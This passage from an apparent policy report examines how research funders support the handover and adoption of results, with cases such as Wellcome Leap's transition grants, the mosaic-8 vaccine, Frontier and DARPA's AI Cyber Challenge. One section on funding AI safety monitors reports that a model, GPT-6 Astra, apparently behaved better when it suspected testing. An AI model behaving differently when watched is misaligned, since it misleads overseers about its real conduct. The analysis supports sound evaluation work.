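A university can hold patents safely, but its licensing office is unlikely to repair software. A start-up has a stronger motive to look after the result, though it may fail and leave the rights to its creditors. A non-profit host, such as the Linux Foundation, can outlast both if somebody pays the programmers.

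Few foundations have staff who can maintain a laboratory instrument or negotiate a licence, so it is easier for the foundation to pay a named caretaker than to hold everything itself. Before the final research payment, the director should have a short list of who holds the patents, code, passwords and data, when each person's funding ends, and who takes over if they leave. Keeping a spare copy of the code with a third party costs little and protects against its loss if a start-up collapses.

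### Wellcome Leap's transition grants

Wellcome Leap's tax return shows part of what a philanthropic ARPA-style programme spends on this stage. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, Leap reported 108 grants worth $71.0 million. Kindora, a fundraising site, lists 50 of them in order of size on its Wellcome Leap page, and eight of those have "transition" in their stated purpose.

| Recipient | Leap programme | Transition grant |
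|---|---|---|
| University of Cape Town | Delta Tissue (disease in human tissue) | $1,447,647 |
| University of Pennsylvania | R3 (making mRNA) | $1,084,383 |
| DNA Script | R3 | $1,082,816 |
| Centillion | R3 | $1,033,711 |
| Brinkworth Design | 1kD (the first 1,000 days of life) | $987,457 |
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | MCPsych (depression) | $720,696 |
| Trestle Biotherapeutics | HOPE (organ replacement) | $669,484 |
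| RiboPro | R3 | $648,325 |

The eight grants total $7,674,519, an average of about $960,000. At least 11% of the year's grant money therefore went to transition. The other 58 grants total about $12.5 million, so the share could not exceed 28% even if all of them were for transition.

Kindora dates these grants to 2025, which seems to be a mistake. Its figure for Leap's total assets, $252.2 million, matches the return for the year ended September 2024 in ProPublica's *Wellcome Leap Inc*. Lucidodata, another site that republishes tax returns, lists the same grants on the 2023 form, which covers a fiscal year starting in 2023. A newer version of Kindora's page, *Wellcome Leap Inc*, labels the next year's return "fiscal year 2026", so Kindora's labels appear to run a year ahead.

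The return for fiscal 2025, which the tax authorities received in August 2026, is less informative. According to Grantable's *Wellcome Leap Inc*, it covers 171 grants worth $145.9 million and gives the purpose of every one as "Global Health Research", so outsiders cannot tell from it which grants were for transition. The fiscal 2023 return lists only one grant, of about $481,000, in a year when Leap's charitable spending was $170 million. Leap evidently reported most of its research payments in another way.

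The two returns allow one check on the transition grants. In fiscal 2024, RiboPro and Centillion, the companies with machines for making mRNA, each received an ordinary research grant and a transition grant, totalling about $2.6 million for RiboPro and $2.7 million for Centillion. If the transition grants had supported the companies until they found customers, Leap's payments should have fallen. According to Grantable, Leap instead paid RiboPro $5.6 million and Centillion $5.0 million in fiscal 2025, roughly twice as much. In January 2026 both companies were in Leap's San Francisco showcase, which named no customer for either.

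The larger payments suggest that a transition grant can be an early instalment of a longer commitment. They don't show that the transition grants failed, because building a machine is expensive and the payments may have been for new work. A foundation should decide in advance how many instalments it will pay. It could release the second half of a grant only when a company, hospital or other user puts in its own money.

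Some funders dislike transition grants because they reward teams that have not found a user. A team that expects a grant has less reason to start looking early, and the funder may keep a favourite project alive long after everyone else has lost interest. Requiring matching money deals with most of this risk, while refusing all such grants would also end projects whose users have slow budget cycles.

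A grant of around $1 million suits a small team that needs another year. It would not pay for a factory, and ARPA-E's SCALEUP awards of up to $19.9 million are a better guide to that cost. It also would not equip a country's clinics, which even Leap's $50 million for Uzima cannot do alone.

### Mosaic-8 and its successor funder

Pamela Bjorkman's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) developed mosaic-8, a vaccine meant to protect against coronaviruses that have not yet infected people. It is a tiny protein particle carrying spike pieces from eight related viruses. Presenting all eight at once should lead the immune system to attack the features they share.

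Leap paid for tests in monkeys. Wellcome Leap (2022) reported that vaccinated animals showed little or no detectable infection, even after exposure to a SARS-like virus that was not among the eight. Based on these results, Bjorkman's group formed a consortium with Oxford University, the British innovation organisation CPI and the biotechnology company Ingenza. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that pays for vaccines against epidemics, promised the consortium up to $30 million.

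The handover was strong in most respects. The scientists who invented the vaccine stayed with it, and the new partners knew how to manufacture medicines. Ingenza was to produce a version in microbes, which should be cheaper. According to the Oxford Vaccine Group, the money covered further laboratory studies, manufacture to clinical standards and a phase 1 trial, the first test of safety in people. CEPI's *Broadly Protective Betacoronavirus Portfolio* (2024) records that the recipients also committed to fair access worldwide if the vaccine succeeds.

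Progress since then has been slow. The headline of Wellcome Leap's (2022) announcement described phase 1 trials as "initiated by CEPI", although CEPI had only promised the money. The consortium hoped to start the trial in 2024, led by the Oxford group, according to Innovation Origins' *All in one vaccine will tackle future coronavirus threats*. Laboratory work was continuing in 2025, when *Broad anti-sarbecovirus responses elicited by a single administration of mosaic-8 RBD-nanoparticle vaccine* described a version given as a single injection that releases later doses after two to four weeks.

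A rival vaccine, GBP511, seems to have reached people before mosaic-8. UW Medicine's *First vaccine against SARS virus family enters human trials* reports that GBP511 is being tested in about 368 healthy adults in Perth, Australia, with results expected by 2028. More than four years after CEPI's promise, the mosaic-8 consortium does not appear to have announced a first injection.

Even a successful trial would not provide an adopter for the vaccine. In CPI's announcement, Bjorkman thanks a Caltech institute for the project's initial funding, Leap for funding the monkey studies and the Gates Foundation for continuing support. CEPI is a fourth funder, and none of the four has promised to buy the vaccine. A successor funder mostly asks whether a result is likely to pass the next test, and can leave the funder after it to work out who will pay for regular use.

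The question is unusually hard here because the vaccine is for a disease that may never appear. Governments might stockpile it, or buy it as a Covid-19 booster, where it would compete with vaccines they already have. Leap thought the faster start could bring full-scale production forward by three to four years, but that helps only if someone orders the doses. A successor funder can also withdraw. CEPI lists its support for another vaccine in the same portfolio, from Codiak BioSciences, as "funding discontinued".

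Leap was still right to hand mosaic-8 to CEPI. No health ministry would have ordered a vaccine tested only in monkeys, and CEPI works with governments that buy vaccines, so it has closer ties to eventual buyers than most foundations do. A director in the same position should ask the successor funder who is expected to pay next and when it will approach them.

### The pneumococcal commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise from buyers about the price they will pay. A vaccine company has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a factory before it sells a dose. Without that promise, buyers can then press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, and the company has little choice but to accept. A company that foresees this may never build the factory.

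The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. The World Bank guaranteed the money, so companies did not have to worry about a donor changing its mind.

A company that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each signed up in 2010 for 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million. The subsidy added $3.50 to the price of each company's first doses, bringing it to $7. After that, the company could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. The $225 million was enough to subsidise about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million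 each company promised. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and the countries themselves paid the rest of the price.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who had helped develop the idea, reviewed the results in 2020. By then more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that it reached poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against severe diarrhoea and had no such commitment.

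Other researchers and campaigners dispute how much of this the commitment achieved. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and GSK's and Pfizer's new versions were already approved or close to approval in 2009, so the commitment can't have caused their invention. The sociologist Donald Light and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that it gave large subsidies to companies already earning well from these vaccines in rich countries, and that hard bargaining would have bought more doses for the same money.

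The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 as the third manufacturer, charging $2 a dose. Supporters can point out that it had a large, predictable market to aim for, while critics can argue that its price suggests $3.50 plus a subsidy was generous. The Serum Institute had also received philanthropic money for development, so push funding contributed to its vaccine too.

The children did get the vaccine, and the comparison with rotavirus is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up delivery, though the two vaccines differ in other ways. The comparison is much weaker evidence that such a commitment can bring about a new invention. A typical ARPA-style programme ends with a prototype, when a company still faces years of technical risk as well as doubts about the price. The commitment would have to be considerably larger to offset both.

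### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier is a private version of the same idea. The payments company Stripe launched it in 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey. They committed to buy $925 million of carbon removal (carbon dioxide taken out of the air and stored) by 2030. Frontier looks for methods that should store the carbon for more than 1,000 years, could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne, and could grow to remove at least half a billion tonnes a year.

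Frontier pays young companies in advance for small amounts of carbon removal, which they may never deliver. It gives more mature companies contracts that pay only for tonnes they have removed. In the first such contract, in 2023, it agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million for 112,000 tonnes, or about $473 a tonne. Companies can show these contracts to a bank or investor when they want to borrow money to build a plant.

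Unlike the pneumococcal scheme, Frontier has no single price and negotiates each contract separately. This suits a field in which nobody knows which method will work best, though a company can't be sure before negotiating what it will earn. Checking the product is also harder than counting vaccine doses, because a company that spreads crushed rock on fields has to estimate how much carbon the rock has absorbed.

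Frontier is the more encouraging example for a foundation because it shows that private organisations can promise to make large purchases without a government. Foundations could pool their money in the same way. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology noted that foundations were already cooperating on climate technology and had jointly funded Fast Grants, whose projects included a universal coronavirus vaccine. But the carbon removal that Frontier buys has few natural customers, so demand will largely disappear if the companies behind Frontier stop buying in 2030 and no law requires anyone else to start.

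### Prizes for integration

A prize can pay for putting a result into use as well as for the result itself. In 2023 DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA worked with ARPA-H because hospitals depend on software that they rarely have the staff to repair. For the competition, DARPA planted flaws in real, widely used programs. The scoring was largely automatic, since tests can show whether a repair stops the flaw and whether the program still works.

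At the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The finalists had to release their systems as free software. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

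This is a good model for a foundation, because integration is work that a research team has no academic reason to do. The sum was small, at about 5% of the $29.5 million in prizes for the whole competition. The incentive also ends when the foundation pays the prize, and a programmer who accepts one repair has not adopted the system that produced it. A foundation could pay half the prize when the system is running and the other half a year later, if the software's maintainers are still using the system.

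Leap has tried a prize without that last step. Its $50 million programme on quantum computing for biology set aside $40 million for research and up to $10 million for prizes. Each team could win $2 million by running its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits (the basic units of such a machine), using a program of a stated complexity. The team also had to show a "clear trajectory" towards beating ordinary computers, which is partly a matter of opinion. To win a $5 million grand prize, a team had to beat ordinary computers.

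In April 2026 Wellcome Leap announced an award to only one of six finalist teams. The team, led by the company Algorithmiq, won $2 million for calculating properties of a light-activated cancer drug. A considerable advantage of prizes is that written conditions limit what the funder must pay for, and here they saved Leap from paying up to $8 million for results that did not meet them. But a team could win without any drug company wanting its calculation, and Leap's next step is to plan another programme.

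| Scheme | What the product must do | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal commitment | Protect against the strains common in poor countries | World Health Organization and an independent committee | Donors, Gavi and the countries |
| Frontier | Store carbon for over 1,000 years | Frontier's reviewers and outside verifiers | A group of companies |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Find and repair flaws without breaking the software | Mostly automatic tests | DARPA and ARPA-H |
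| Leap's quantum prize | Run a biological application on a large enough machine | Leap | Leap |

University teams can't borrow against money they might win from a prize or receive under a purchase promise. DARPA gave seven small companies up to $1 million each before its semi-final, and Leap paid for research first. A foundation that offers only a prize will mostly attract companies that already have capital.

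### Could a funder promise to buy an AI safety method?

Pull funding in AI safety has so far mostly meant prizes for ideas or tests. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later separated, paid out $274,000 for proposals on how to get an AI system to report the information it has. The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 for new safety tests in its SafeBench competition. In both cases, judges could choose the winners whether or not a lab used their work.

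A promise to buy needs a written specification, a result that outsiders can verify and a buyer who can pay. The invented monitor could meet the first two requirements. Its targets for catching violations and avoiding false alarms are already in writing, and a safety institute could test whether it meets them using violations the developers have never seen. The specification would have to refer to the lab's current model and require a new test at least once a year.

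A method for training a model to be honest would be much harder to verify. As Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra, low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. A foundation that paid for low misbehaviour rates could therefore reward a method that teaches models to recognise tests. No agreed measurement yet rules this out, so a promise to buy such a method would be premature, and ordinary research grants are a better use of the money.

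The largest difficulty is finding a buyer. Suppose the foundation uses the $3 million it saved on the monitoring project to subsidise the first buyers. For each of the first three labs that agree to pay a supplier $500,000 a year for four years, the foundation adds $500,000 a year for the first two years. It pays nothing if no lab signs or the monitor fails its yearly check.

The offer would matter a lot to the supplier, which could expect $3 million from each lab's contract and hire people on the strength of it. It would matter much less to the lab, because $500,000 is small compared with the cost of its own engineers' time. The countries in the pneumococcal scheme wanted the vaccine but couldn't afford it. A frontier lab already has the money for a monitor but may not be interested in one, and a subsidy would do little to change that.

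Safety institutes resemble those countries more closely, because they want good tests and some have very small budgets. Several foundations could promise to top up what institutes pay for a new, secret set of test questions every six months, and the institutes would take over the full price after three years. Institutes could check the questions against a written standard and share the cost. If the institutes did not take over the price, the foundations would at least know when to stop. Labs that already want a monitor but lack time to install it would benefit more from an integration prize, which could pay the outside team to install it.

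### When a reserve is worth the money

A simple calculation shows when a foundation should hold money back for the interval. In this invented example, ten projects cost $50 million, and each has a 0.4 chance of working. If a project works, there is a 0.6 chance that somebody still wants the result, a 0.5 chance that the user can integrate it, and a 0.4 chance that the team and the result survive the interval.

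The chance that a project passes all four stages is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.048. Ten projects therefore give 0.48 expected adoptions, at about $104 million each. If a $5 million reserve raises the chance of surviving the interval to 0.8, expected adoptions double to 0.96 and the cost of each falls to about $57 million.

Spending the reserve's $5 million on an eleventh project instead would add only 0.048 expected adoptions, a tenth of what the reserve adds. The reserve lowers the cost per adoption as long as it raises the chance of survival from 0.4 to more than 0.44. The amount is also plausible, since about four projects should work and each would get $1.25 million, a little more than Leap's average transition grant.

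A foundation could do everything right, spend $55 million and still see no project adopted, even though the average is nearly one adoption. If the ten projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that none reaches an adopter falls from 61% to 36%.

The answer changes if the main obstacle is weak demand. The table compares the original case with one in which the chance that somebody still wants a working result is 0.1 instead of 0.6. It also includes a third case, in which teams fail during the interval because no user will commit, so the reserve only delays their failure.

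| Case | Total cost | Expected adoptions | Cost per adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, no reserve | $50 million | 0.48 | $104 million |
| Original figures, reserve works | $55 million | 0.96 | $57 million |
| Original figures, reserve only delays the end | $55 million | 0.48 | $115 million |
| Weak demand, no reserve | $50 million | 0.08 | $625 million |
| Weak demand, reserve works | $55 million | 0.16 | $344 million |
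| Weak demand, $5 million raises demand to 0.3 | $55 million | 0.24 | $229 million |

With weak demand, the reserve still doubles expected adoptions, but they start so low that each extra one costs about $63 million. Spending the $5 million on creating demand would produce more adoptions than the reserve if it more than doubled the chance that somebody wants the result, and tripling that chance would be enough. The money could pay, for example, for a transition manager from the first year or for work on a standard that the Illinois audits could use. In the original case, the reserve is the better choice, because even raising the chance of demand from 0.6 to 1 would give only 0.8 expected adoptions.

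Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, money helps most where it raises a chance by the largest proportion. A director should usually start with the lowest chance, provided that money can change it. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which they seldom are. A team with an eager user is more likely to survive the interval, because the user may lend it an engineer or help it find a grant. If most of the teams that break up had no interested user, a reserve will mainly keep unwanted projects going.

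The director can find out which case applies by spending the reserve in two steps. The first $1 million would fund the four working projects for about three months each while the director asks their likely users for a budget and a date. On the original figures, two or three of the projects will have a user who still wants the result, and those projects can share the other $4 million. If no project has such a user, the foundation should keep the $4 million or use it to look for demand before paying for more research in the same field.

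## Judging whether a result was adopted

Some years after paying for a handover, a foundation needs to find out whether anyone uses the result. The answer depends heavily on what it counts as use. GAO could not give a transition rate for DARPA's 150 programmes because the agency's definitions were inconsistent. Nextgov reported a disagreement over ships' hulls in which DARPA cited further development and GAO cited the end of funding, and a yes-or-no label can record only one of those facts.

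A user can accept a technology and never use it, as happened with many of the products that the Navy tracked after delivery. The usual definition of transition doesn't settle whether such a technology was adopted. GAO's *Small Business Innovation Research* describes transition as passing technologies on to users, such as weapons programmes or troops in the field.

### Five levels of use

An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by recording how far each result got. The table gives five levels, with a test for each.

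| Level | Test | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Someone outside the programme relies on the result in a document | The team's own papers, or a mention in a long list of references |
| Tried once | An outside organisation's staff ran it on their own patients, pupils or models, and can give the date | A demonstration by the research team |
| Used in a reported decision | A record names both the result and the decision it affected | A statement that the work "informed our thinking" |
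| Built into a routine process | The organisation has used it at least twice without the research team's help, and a member of staff has the job of using it | A second pilot |
| Required by contract or law | A clause, licence condition or rule demands it, and somebody checks | A recommendation or a voluntary promise |

An organisation becomes an adopter at the fourth level if it also pays. Use is harder to drop at the fifth level, but an organisation can satisfy a rule on paper, so an output should count as fifth-level only if it also passes the test for routine use.

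The first three levels describe events, so a finding that a result reached one of them stays true. Routine use can stop, so the assessor has to give dates for it. One OpenAI system card that compares a score on an outside test with a warning level is good evidence of a reported decision, but establishing routine use takes the cards for two or three successive models.

### Why the usual measures mislead

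ARPA-style programmes often point to the money that investors put in afterwards. Hart and Kearney (2017) report in *ARPA-E* that by February 2017 the agency had given about $1.5 billion to 580 project teams. Those teams had formed 56 companies and raised more than $1.8 billion in private follow-on funding, or about $1.20 for every dollar from ARPA-E.

The total does not show how many of the 580 teams raised anything. Hart and Kearney found that companies with ARPA-E money were especially likely to be among the top 10% of clean-energy start-ups by funds raised, so a few large deals may account for much of the total. It also does not show whether anyone bought a product, since investors fund companies that they expect to have customers later. Hart and Kearney had the narrower aim of rebutting the Trump administration's claim that private investors would pay for these projects if ARPA-E closed.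 Follow-on funding is relevant to that argument, but it is weak evidence that anyone used the results.

Private investment may not be an independent judgement of the technology. Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as US energy secretary, says in Grove's *how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (2026) that private money was the only measure of success the agency could point to "in spades". He adds that venture investors are not well equipped to evaluate technology, and that it was important for ARPA-E's scientists and engineers to do so. If investors followed the agency's judgement, a funder who cites their money as outside confirmation is partly counting its own judgement twice.

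Downloads are even weaker evidence. A company's automated systems may download the same software hundreds of times a day, while a lab may download it once and use it for years. Counts of publications and meetings measure effort, not how many people used the results. *Accelerating impact* (2025), a government brief on Britain's Global Challenges Research Fund, reports that the fund, which paid for research on problems in poorer countries, produced 12,571 publications and 9,726 "engagement activities".

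Announcements of interest or partnership can come before any use. One of the fund's projects developed tracking devices for small boats, and authorities in Mauritius, Senegal, Namibia and several other places expressed interest in trying them. The devices do not reach the second level until one of those authorities puts one on a boat.

The UK agency ARIA has chosen three interim measures, which it calls community, capability and capital flows. Grove reported that by February 2026 ARIA had created 15 companies, and that nine others had set up a UK headquarters after working with it. These measures are sensible for a three-year-old agency, because hardly any of its results could be in routine use yet. ARIA will need a measure of use before its first programmes close.

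Wellcome has published five criteria for Leap, which will count as a success if by 2030 it has produced "a small number of breakthroughs" that:

- change practice, theories, standards or approaches within a field;
- transform how a health problem is addressed;
- open up new areas of research;
- arrive in 5–10 years instead of 20;
- attract further funding, development or commercialisation.

The second criterion clearly concerns use. The first does too when the change is in practice or standards, but a new area of research may produce only citations. Judging the claim about speed requires guessing what would have happened without Leap. The last criterion is by far the easiest to meet. The coronavirus vaccine mosaic-8 met it as soon as CEPI promised its money in 2022, and no buyer has appeared since. Wellcome does not specify how many breakthroughs make a small number, or whether each one has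 to meet all five criteria, which would be a demanding test. If one criterion is enough, Leap could pass without any patient benefiting.

### How evaluators traced use in the Global Challenges Research Fund

The Global Challenges Research Fund made more than 3,000 grants between 2016 and its closure in March 2025, from a planned budget of £1.5 billion. Seventeen British funding bodies chose the projects through their own systems, so it was not an ARPA-style programme. But it had the same difficulty finding out what happened after a grant ended, and the government paid for an unusually large evaluation. Over five years, the evaluators reviewed 392 awards in depth, surveyed 2,336 award teams and consulted more than 650 people in Britain and abroad.

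Leavy, Vogel and Hepworth (2024) wrote the part of *Evaluation of the Global Challenges Research Fund* that is most useful for a foundation. They used contribution analysis to study groups of awards in India, Kenya, Vietnam, Lebanon and the southern Indian Ocean. For each group, they wrote down the steps that were supposed to lead from the research to its use, then looked for evidence of each step in documents and in interviews with researchers and their partners. They rated the strength of the evidence as high, sufficient, limited or insufficient. A high rating required different kinds of sources to agree, such as documents and several sorts of people involved.

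Of the 36 awards the evaluators analysed, 15 had supported the uptake of an innovation (42%), 11 had contributed to a policy (31%) and three had strengthened a market (8%). The evaluators had sampled 45 awards, but some researchers did not reply, mainly because their awards had ended. If none of the nine missing awards led to any use, the first two figures fall to 33% and 24%. The evaluators also replaced some unresponsive teams with others, which probably favours projects that were still active. They acknowledge that the sample could not represent the whole fund, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for all 3,000 grants.

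The 26 findings on innovation and policy differ widely in their level of use. In Kenya, officials adopted a map of suitable sites for fish cages as the licensing tool for fish farming on Lake Victoria, which reaches the fifth level if somebody enforces the licences. In Vietnam, people used an app to monitor the quality of a rice crop, but there was no evidence yet of wider adoption. In Lebanon, researchers discussed the schooling of marginalised young people with officials, but the economic crisis left no room to turn this into policy. Leavy and colleagues found that political and other local conditions were the factor most strongly associated with little progress, so a low level of use is not always the research team's fault.

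When a result is not adopted, the team is sometimes at least partly at fault. One team tried emergency transponders on small fishing boats and failed because it had not involved the fishers enough and did not know they were worried that the authorities would use the devices to watch them. Another team studied how squid off South Africa respond to warmer currents, but the officials in charge wanted early warning that stocks were about to collapse and could not see how to use the data in their decisions.

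The published accounts also disagree about which government took an interest in one result. An Indian project developed a way to detect water hyacinth, an invasive weed, and a Kenyan PhD student helped bring the method to Lake Victoria. According to Leavy and colleagues, this interested the state government of Orissa in India, which paid for composting and recycling the weed. According to *Accelerating impact*, the interested government was Kenya's. An assessor would have to ask both governments for a budget document before recording who had paid.

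The brief describes EASOS, a satellite system that warned Malaysian officials of floods, oil spills and deforestation. 23 government agencies had helped create and test it. When the project ended, a British partner kept the service going with its own money and issued free alerts to show potential customers what they were worth. An agency that acts on those alerts every week has reached routine use, but it is not yet an adopter because the supplier is paying.

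### Checks after one, three and five years

Before the programme closes, the director lists every output, who holds it, who is expected to use it and by when. The foundation then freezes the list so that nobody can remove disappointing items later. The research contracts should require teams to answer questions for five years and to pass on the names of users, because some of the Global Challenges researchers would not share their partners' contact details. The assessor should have no stake in the programme.

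A simple form is enough to judge whether a result was adopted. *Annexes to GCRF Evaluation Research Quality Plus Plus Synthesis Report* contains one with separate ratings for how well a project was positioned for use and for its results, each with a mark for the strength of the evidence. A foundation could likewise record readiness, level of use and confidence in separate columns. If they are averaged together, a polished tool with no users may get a respectable score.

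**After one year,** the assessor contacts every expected user, asks for the dates of any trials, and checks that the code, data and passwords are in their listed locations. The assessor also saves emails and planning documents before people change jobs. It is too early to calculate a final rate. Defense One's *DOD falls short in measuring SBIR effectiveness, GAO says* (2014) reports that several years can pass between the end of a small company's defence research project and military use of its technology, by which time officials struggle to link the two. Users rarely trace this link themselves, since military buyers often spend nothing on monitoring these projects.

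**After three years,** the assessor tests whether the result is in routine use. The user should be able to give the last two dates on which it used the result, the job title of the person responsible and the budget that funds the work. The assessor also looks for unexpected users by searching for the idea as well as the programme's name, because a result can reach a user through another organisation, as METR's time horizon reached an OpenAI system card through the UK institute.

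After five years, the assessor repeats the check and asks what has replaced any result that is no longer in use. A test that a lab ran for four years and then replaced with a better one counts as adopted, but a monitor that the lab switched off when the person who championed it left does not.

If each output takes two days per round, three rounds for twenty outputs take 120 days. At $800 a day that costs $96,000, or 0.8% of a $12 million programme. The foundation has to set the money aside at the start, since nobody will feel responsible for it five years after the programme ends.

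### Would it have happened anyway?

Even if a lab runs a programme's test every month, it may have been about to build the same test itself. Evaluators call what would have happened without the programme the counterfactual. Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, asks in Grove's article whether DARPA "pushed the technology faster than it would otherwise have gone". He notes that Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently developed packet switching, the technique behind the internet. That suggests the idea would have existed without DARPA, but it doesn't show when anyone else would have paid to build a network with it.

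This case suggests that, without a programme, a similar result would often have come later. Suppose a lab uses a programme's test for five years. Without the programme, the lab had a 70% chance of building an equivalent a year later and a 30% chance of never building one. The programme therefore added an expected 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 years of use, less than half of the five years that a simple count would credit to it.

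Nobody can observe these chances directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on them.

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a lab's design predates the programme's first release, the programme did not supply the idea. If the lab started work a week after the release, the programme probably had some influence, although the lab may only have been waiting for a convenient moment.

Internal documents are better evidence of adoption than public ones. A budget request may list the alternatives a ministry considered, and a software project's version history can show whether engineers copied the programme's code or wrote their own. Labs rarely show outsiders such material, but an embedded evaluator could confirm a few facts without publishing the documents.

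Before mentioning the programme in an interview, the assessor should ask what the organisation would have used instead of the result. Researchers tend to overstate their influence, and a lab's engineers may prefer to credit their own work, so it helps to ask someone who opposed the adoption what changed the decision. SQW's *Knowledge Exchange Funding Novel Evaluation Methods* proposes collecting such evidence into a "contribution story" about a funder's role. This gives a plausible account that others can challenge. It falls short of a measurement but is far better than a list of successes.

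Rejected applicants can serve as a comparison group, as they did in the Nature Energy study of ARPA-E's start-ups. A study like that needs many more cases than one foundation usually has, but a small programme can still follow the five or six proposals it narrowly turned down. If one of those teams found other money and got its test into the same lab, the programme's support was less essential than it seemed. To do this, the foundation has to keep the rejected proposals and ask the applicants for permission to contact them later.

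A sudden loss of funding can also show which groups depended on it. After Britain cut its aid budget in 2021, many of the Global Challenges networks failed to consolidate. Those that lasted did so largely through the efforts of individual researchers, who had often known each other before the fund existed. The money seems to have mattered least to these surviving networks, so an assessor who counted only them would give the fund too much credit for their survival.

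Leavy and colleagues conclude that the fund's awards made faster progress than the fund had planned for, with long-term outcomes appearing within nine years instead of 10 to 12. This is encouraging, but the plan may just have been cautious, and the comparison does not show what Kenya's regulators would have done about fish farms without the British money.

### Scoring an invented programme

In this invented example, a foundation spends $12 million over three years on ways to check AI agents. The programme ends with twenty outputs: eight tests, five software tools, three monitoring methods and four findings. The table shows how many outputs reached each level or higher.

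| Level required | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) | 18 (90%) |
| Tried once | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Used in a reported decision | 3 (15%) | 6 (30%) | 7 (35%) |
| Built into a routine process | 1 (5%) | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) |
| Routine, and the user pays | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Required by contract or law | 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |

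After three years, the foundation could report an adoption rate of 85% or 5% from the same evidence, depending on what it counts as adoption. Three outputs are in routine use by then. One lab runs a test on every major model and has named the test in its Illinois framework, so an auditor has to check that it does. A second lab uses a set of planted violations. A safety institute uses a tool for reading agents' logs, but the foundation still pays the programmer who maintains it.

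Two years later, the second lab has replaced the programme's set of violations with one it built itself, and the institute has taken over the programmer's salary. Citations have kept rising while routine use has fallen. There are still two paying users, but one of them is new.

The adoption rate also depends on which outputs are counted. Suppose five of the twenty outputs never worked, and the four findings needed only readers. That leaves eleven usable outputs that needed an adopter. After five years, two have one, a rate of 18%, and the other nine are adoption gaps. The foundation should publish this figure beside the 10% for all twenty outputs, because the 18% shows how well it found users and the 10% shows what it got for its money.

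The assessor then asks what would have happened without the programme. Emails show that the first lab had already budgeted for a similar test, to start a year later. The institute had no such plan and knew of no other tool. The programme can reasonably claim that it led to lasting adoption at the institute and brought adoption at the first lab forward by about a year.

### Early signs of failure

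A director or assessor can often see an adoption failing long before the five-year check. These signs deserve a phone call:

- The named contact has left, and nobody at the organisation knows who took over.
- The tool has had no updates for six months, although the models it monitors have changed.
- Nobody outside the original team has reported a fault or asked a question.
- The research team still runs the tool on the user's behalf.
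- The user wants a second pilot, again at the foundation's expense.
- The user praises the work but cannot name next year's budget for it.

A lack of updates, public mentions or complaints can be harmless. A fixed set of data may need no updates, and a lab may have its own reasons for not discussing a tool it uses daily. A lack of complaints is probably the most commonly misread sign, because people take it to mean that everything works. Software in regular use nearly always produces complaints, so a tool that has gone a year without one is either very well programmed or unused. The assessor can usually find out which by asking the organisation when it last ran the tool.
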